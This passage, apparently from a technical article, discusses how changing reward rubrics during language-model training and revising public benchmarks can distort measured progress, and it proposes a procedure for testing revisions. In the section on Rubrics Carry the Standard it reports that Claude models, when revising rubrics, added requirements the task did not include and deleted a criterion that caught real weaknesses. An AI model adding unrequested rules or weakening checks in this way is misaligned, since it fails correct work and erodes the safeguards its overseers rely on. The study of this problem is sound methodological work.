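| Later checkpoint | 10/10 = 1.00 | 10/15 = 0.67 |

If the developer switched rubrics between the two checkpoints, the training log would show 0.70 and then 0.67, as if almost nothing had happened. But the score rose by 0.30 under the old rubric and fell by 0.13 under the revised one. The figure in the log mixes two changes:

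> 0.67 − 0.70 = (0.67 − 0.80) + (0.80 − 0.70) = −0.13 + 0.10

The first bracket compares different answers under the same rubric, and the second compares the same answer under different rubrics.

Scoring every checkpoint under both rubrics separates the two changes, but it doesn't show which rubric is better. If the revision had given 5 points for using the word "burn", the early answer's score would also have risen from 0.70 to 0.80. Judging the revision requires a measure that doesn't depend on either rubric.

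### Revising only the saturated criteria

*RARE* tests revisions in this way. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write video scripts from short requests, with separate policies for 2D animation, 3D and stop-motion animation, and live action. GPT-5.4 wrote and revised the criteria, and another model graded the scripts during training.

In the prompt-level version, each prompt has its own rubric. When all eight scripts in a group get full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 may replace it with one that covers a remaining difference in quality. It replaces up to three criteria at a time and keeps the rest unchanged. The grader then scores the same eight scripts on the replacements before the policy updates. In one example, all eight scripts contained the elements the user asked for, so the replacement checked whether the story explained its events. One script scored zero because it attributed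 its ghost to a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained.

In the task-level version, all prompts for one type of video share six criteria, which GPT-5.4 revises five times during training. The program accepts a revision if the new rubric gives at least two different scores across a sample of scripts and changes their average reward by no more than 0.35. These checks prevent a sudden jump in the reward, but they don't test whether the rubric improved, since a rubric about bullet points could also pass.

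The researchers tested the policies on 596 new requests using twelve fixed measures, such as whether the plot makes sense and whether a crew could film the scenes. Scores are out of 100 and are averaged over four training runs.

| Rubric used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 63.7 |
| One per prompt, static | 72.0 |
| One per prompt, with replacements that reward merits | 74.0 |
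| One per prompt, with replacements that target faults | 75.8 |
| Shared, static | 72.8 |
| Shared, revised five times | 73.9 |

GPT-5.4 also graded this test, so the policies may have learned to write what GPT-5.4 scores highly. Human judgements offer some reassurance. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which policy had written them. They preferred the policy trained with fault-targeting replacements on 38 pairs and the static one on 13.

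The researchers also plotted the share of starting criteria that had saturated at least once. The curves steepen late in training, which supports checking for saturation throughout the run. But the share is cumulative, so it can't fall, and it includes any criterion on which even one group of eight scripts got full marks.

A further check shows how changing the criteria can mislead. The researchers sampled new scripts at two checkpoints and scored them on both the old criteria and their replacements.

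| Checkpoint | Replaced criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first pass through the data | 0.943 | 0.906 |
| End of training | 0.957 | 0.931 |

The policy improved on both sets of criteria. But if the first checkpoint were scored on the old criteria and the second on the new ones, the log would show a decline from 0.943 to 0.931.

### Training two copies of one checkpoint

To test whether a revision caused an improvement, the researchers trained two copies of the same checkpoint for 20 more steps, one with the original shared rubric and the other with the first accepted revision. They did this once for each type of video and tested both copies every five steps on the fixed measures. The average lead of the copy trained with the revised rubric grew from 0.12 points after five steps to 0.79 after 20, and that copy finished ahead on all three types.

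Both copies started with the same parameters, optimiser settings and random state, and saw the same prompts in the same order. Any improvement that 20 more steps would have brought without the revision should therefore appear in both. Comparing the policy before and after a revision can't separate that improvement from the revision's effect.

The advantage is small, however, and the researchers report no repeat runs or margins of error for this test. If we assume that scores for scripts answering the same request have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would typically shift the average gap by about 0.6 points. A revision with no effect would also finish ahead on all three types one time in eight.

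The copies split off about a sixth of the way through training, so the test covers only the first of five revisions. A later revision might help less, or the advantage might disappear after more steps. The test also didn't cover prompt-level revision, which produced the larger gains in the full runs.

In *RubricOpt*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a different training method. They trained a policy on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, including the rubric in the training prompt but removing it for testing. After one round, the policy revised its own rubric, adding seven words to require that common knowledge be "explicitly sourced". They then trained one copy of the policy with the old wording and one with the new.

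| | BBH (reasoning) | MT-Bench (conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second round | 14.96 | 6.93 |
| After, with the old wording | 18.05 | 6.42 |
| After, with the new wording | 17.80 | 6.83 |

Reasoning improved slightly more in the copy that kept the old wording, and the new wording prevented most of the decline in conversation. Without that copy for comparison, the revision would seem to have improved reasoning and harmed conversation. The comparison used only a single pair of runs. The feedback behind the revision also came from some of the same questions used in the test, so the result doesn't show how the new wording would do on unseen questions.

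### Rules for accepting a revision

Training two copies is expensive, so it makes sense to reject bad revisions first. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested several rules for doing this. Their rubrics graded security reports on simulated cloud systems, and a report passed only if it met every criterion. The researchers had planted the weaknesses in these systems, so they knew which reports were correct.

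Claude models first reviewed the rubrics for four rounds without any labelled examples. A hand-written rubric had passed 97.2% of correct reports. After the reviews it passed between 5.6% and 63.9%, depending on the model, mainly because the models had added requirements for advice on fixing the problems, which wasn't part of the task. The models also weakened a rubric that an earlier revision had improved using labelled reports. In most systems, Claude Opus deleted a criterion it called vague, which was whether the report covered every other real weakness. The share of unexpected omissions that the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

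A weighted sum would probably reduce the effect of an unnecessary requirement. When the researchers let reports pass despite failing one criterion, the share of correct reports that passed a model-written rubric rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. But in training, even a small reward for unwanted advice would encourage more of it.

A simple rule is to accept a revision if the rubric still does well on labelled examples. One revision accepted under this rule changed no verdicts on the labelled reports, but on other systems it cut the share of correct reports that passed from 95.8% to 70.8%.

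Another rule applies to individual criteria. It blocks the deletion of any criterion that alone catches a faulty report, and the addition of any that fails a correct report. This kept the rubrics from becoming much too strict, but it couldn't protect the criterion on other weaknesses. Each system had only one labelled example of a report that omitted them, and the researchers held that example out to test the rule.

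Combining this rule with a ban on changing any criterion that came from people or labelled examples worked best, keeping nine of ten series of revisions within five points of their starting quality. The researchers used only Claude models as graders and revisers, so other models might drift differently.

The labels have to come from outside the model that revises the rubric. When a model wrote its own test reports, the grader's verdicts matched the model's intended ones on at least 71 of 72, but the rubric still failed 94% of the correct reports. One revision based on 36 labelled reports raised the share of correct reports passed from 5.6% to more than 80%.

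### What should stay constant

Criteria on safety and factual accuracy should normally stay in the rubric, even when every answer meets them. *RARE*'s rule could remove them. Once all the burn answers recommended cool running water, the rule would allow that criterion to be replaced, even though it is the most important one. Keeping it would add only the work of grading it.

A saturated criterion may also become useful again. In *RARE*, all eight scripts had full marks on the criteria that GPT-5.4 replaced. When the researchers sampled eight new scripts at the end of the first pass, at least one lost marks on those old criteria in 44% of cases. The replacements did only somewhat better, at 53%.

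*AMARIS* (2026) therefore keeps some criteria fixed and allows others to change. *MetaRubric* (2026) allows criteria to be reworded, but a model compares each new version with the original and rejects it if it weakens the requirement or introduces a new target. That suits a safety criterion, but a method that allowed only rewording could never add something the rubric had left out.

A requirement that stays constant may still need new details. For example, adding egg white to the list of harmful burn remedies doesn't change the criterion's aim. Criteria on structure, style and level of detail can change more freely, because which ones are useful depends on what the policy already does well.

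Those criteria can also overfit the current policy. If the policy puts all its padding under the heading "Complications", a criterion that penalises that heading will distinguish between its current answers but miss the same padding in a bulleted list. In *RARE*, the replacement criteria gave different scores to the scripts that had prompted them in 72% of cases, but did so for new scripts at the end of training in only 43%. Some of that drop is a success, because the policy had learned to meet the new criteria, but some criteria may have fitted the original scripts too closely. Testing each new criterion on answers from an older checkpoint and a different model would help distinguish these two causes.

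### A procedure for testing revisions

A developer could combine these checks as follows.

1. Before training, set aside a test set of prompts with human-written rubrics. Don't train on these prompts or use them to suggest new criteria. Include at least two examples of each rare but serious fault.
2. When a revision is ready, score the same stored answers under the old and new rubrics. Have experts read a random sample of the new criteria, along with the answers whose scores changed most.
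3. If the revision passes, train copies of one checkpoint under each rubric with all other settings the same. Repeat each run at least once to see how much the results vary by chance.
4. Compare the copies on the test set. Also have people, or models from a family that didn't write the criteria, compare their answers without seeing either rubric, because the test rubrics will have omissions too.
5. Apply a rule chosen in advance. For example, reverse the revision if its advantage is no larger than the difference between repeat runs, or if safety gets worse. Restore the earlier checkpoint as well as the old rubric, because the policy has already learned from the revised one.

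Each reward in the log should carry a version number that identifies the criteria, weights, grader and grading instructions. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that use computers, is versioned in a similar way. Its maintainers publish each correction as a new release instead of editing an existing one, and they compare scores only within a release.

Testing each of *RARE*'s five task-level revisions with a 20-step copy would add 100 steps to runs that took 94 to 132 steps, even without repeats. Testing each revision this way is impossible when criteria change at every update. The developer can instead test the revision method by revising the rubric for one copy and keeping it fixed for the other.

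### Revising a published benchmark

Changing the scoring scale does little harm in GRPO, because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt under the same rubric. But a public benchmark compares models released years apart, so revising its rubric can make older scores misleading.

Published rubrics contain faults worth fixing. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, reports 67 problems found in review and traces about a third of them to the original criteria. One HealthBench rubric, for a 50-year-old's question about cancer screening, gives 7 points for listing screenings for other conditions, but other criteria penalise straying from the question.

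In Scale AI's *MultiChallenge*, a test of long conversations, each task has one yes-or-no question for the grader, such as whether any suggested dessert contains nuts. In February 2026, after the benchmark's release, the company revised 54 tasks and changed the grader to Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that the revision tightened questions and removed cases in which several answers could be correct. Agreement between the grader and people rose by more than five percentage points, and the company reran the latest models.

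Gupta and Siegel say that the benchmark is fundamentally as difficult as before, but they don't give scores for the same answers under the old and new versions. The questions and the grader changed at the same time, so their separate effects are unknown. The best score in March was 65.67, and Scale Labs now lists one of 81.95. Both scores came after the revision, so the rise probably reflects better models, unless the test has changed again.

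*WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the original version of WorkBench, a benchmark that tests agents on office tasks, and 57% on the corrected version. Without both scores, a newer model's 57% on the corrected version would look like an eight-point improvement over GPT-4.

Maintainers can also state which scores are comparable. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, lists every release and what changed in it. Its third and fourth updates only added models, so earlier scores remained valid. A later update corrected the answer to one question and rescored the stored replies.

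Rescoring stored answers can introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines this in τ²-bench, a test of agents on airline, telecom and banking tasks. New grading criteria changed the verdict on 77 of 800 airline attempts, in both directions, and reversed the ranking of two models. On the telecom tasks, a compatibility fault lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without any error message. A maintainer can catch faults like this by also rescoring some attempts whose correct scores are known.
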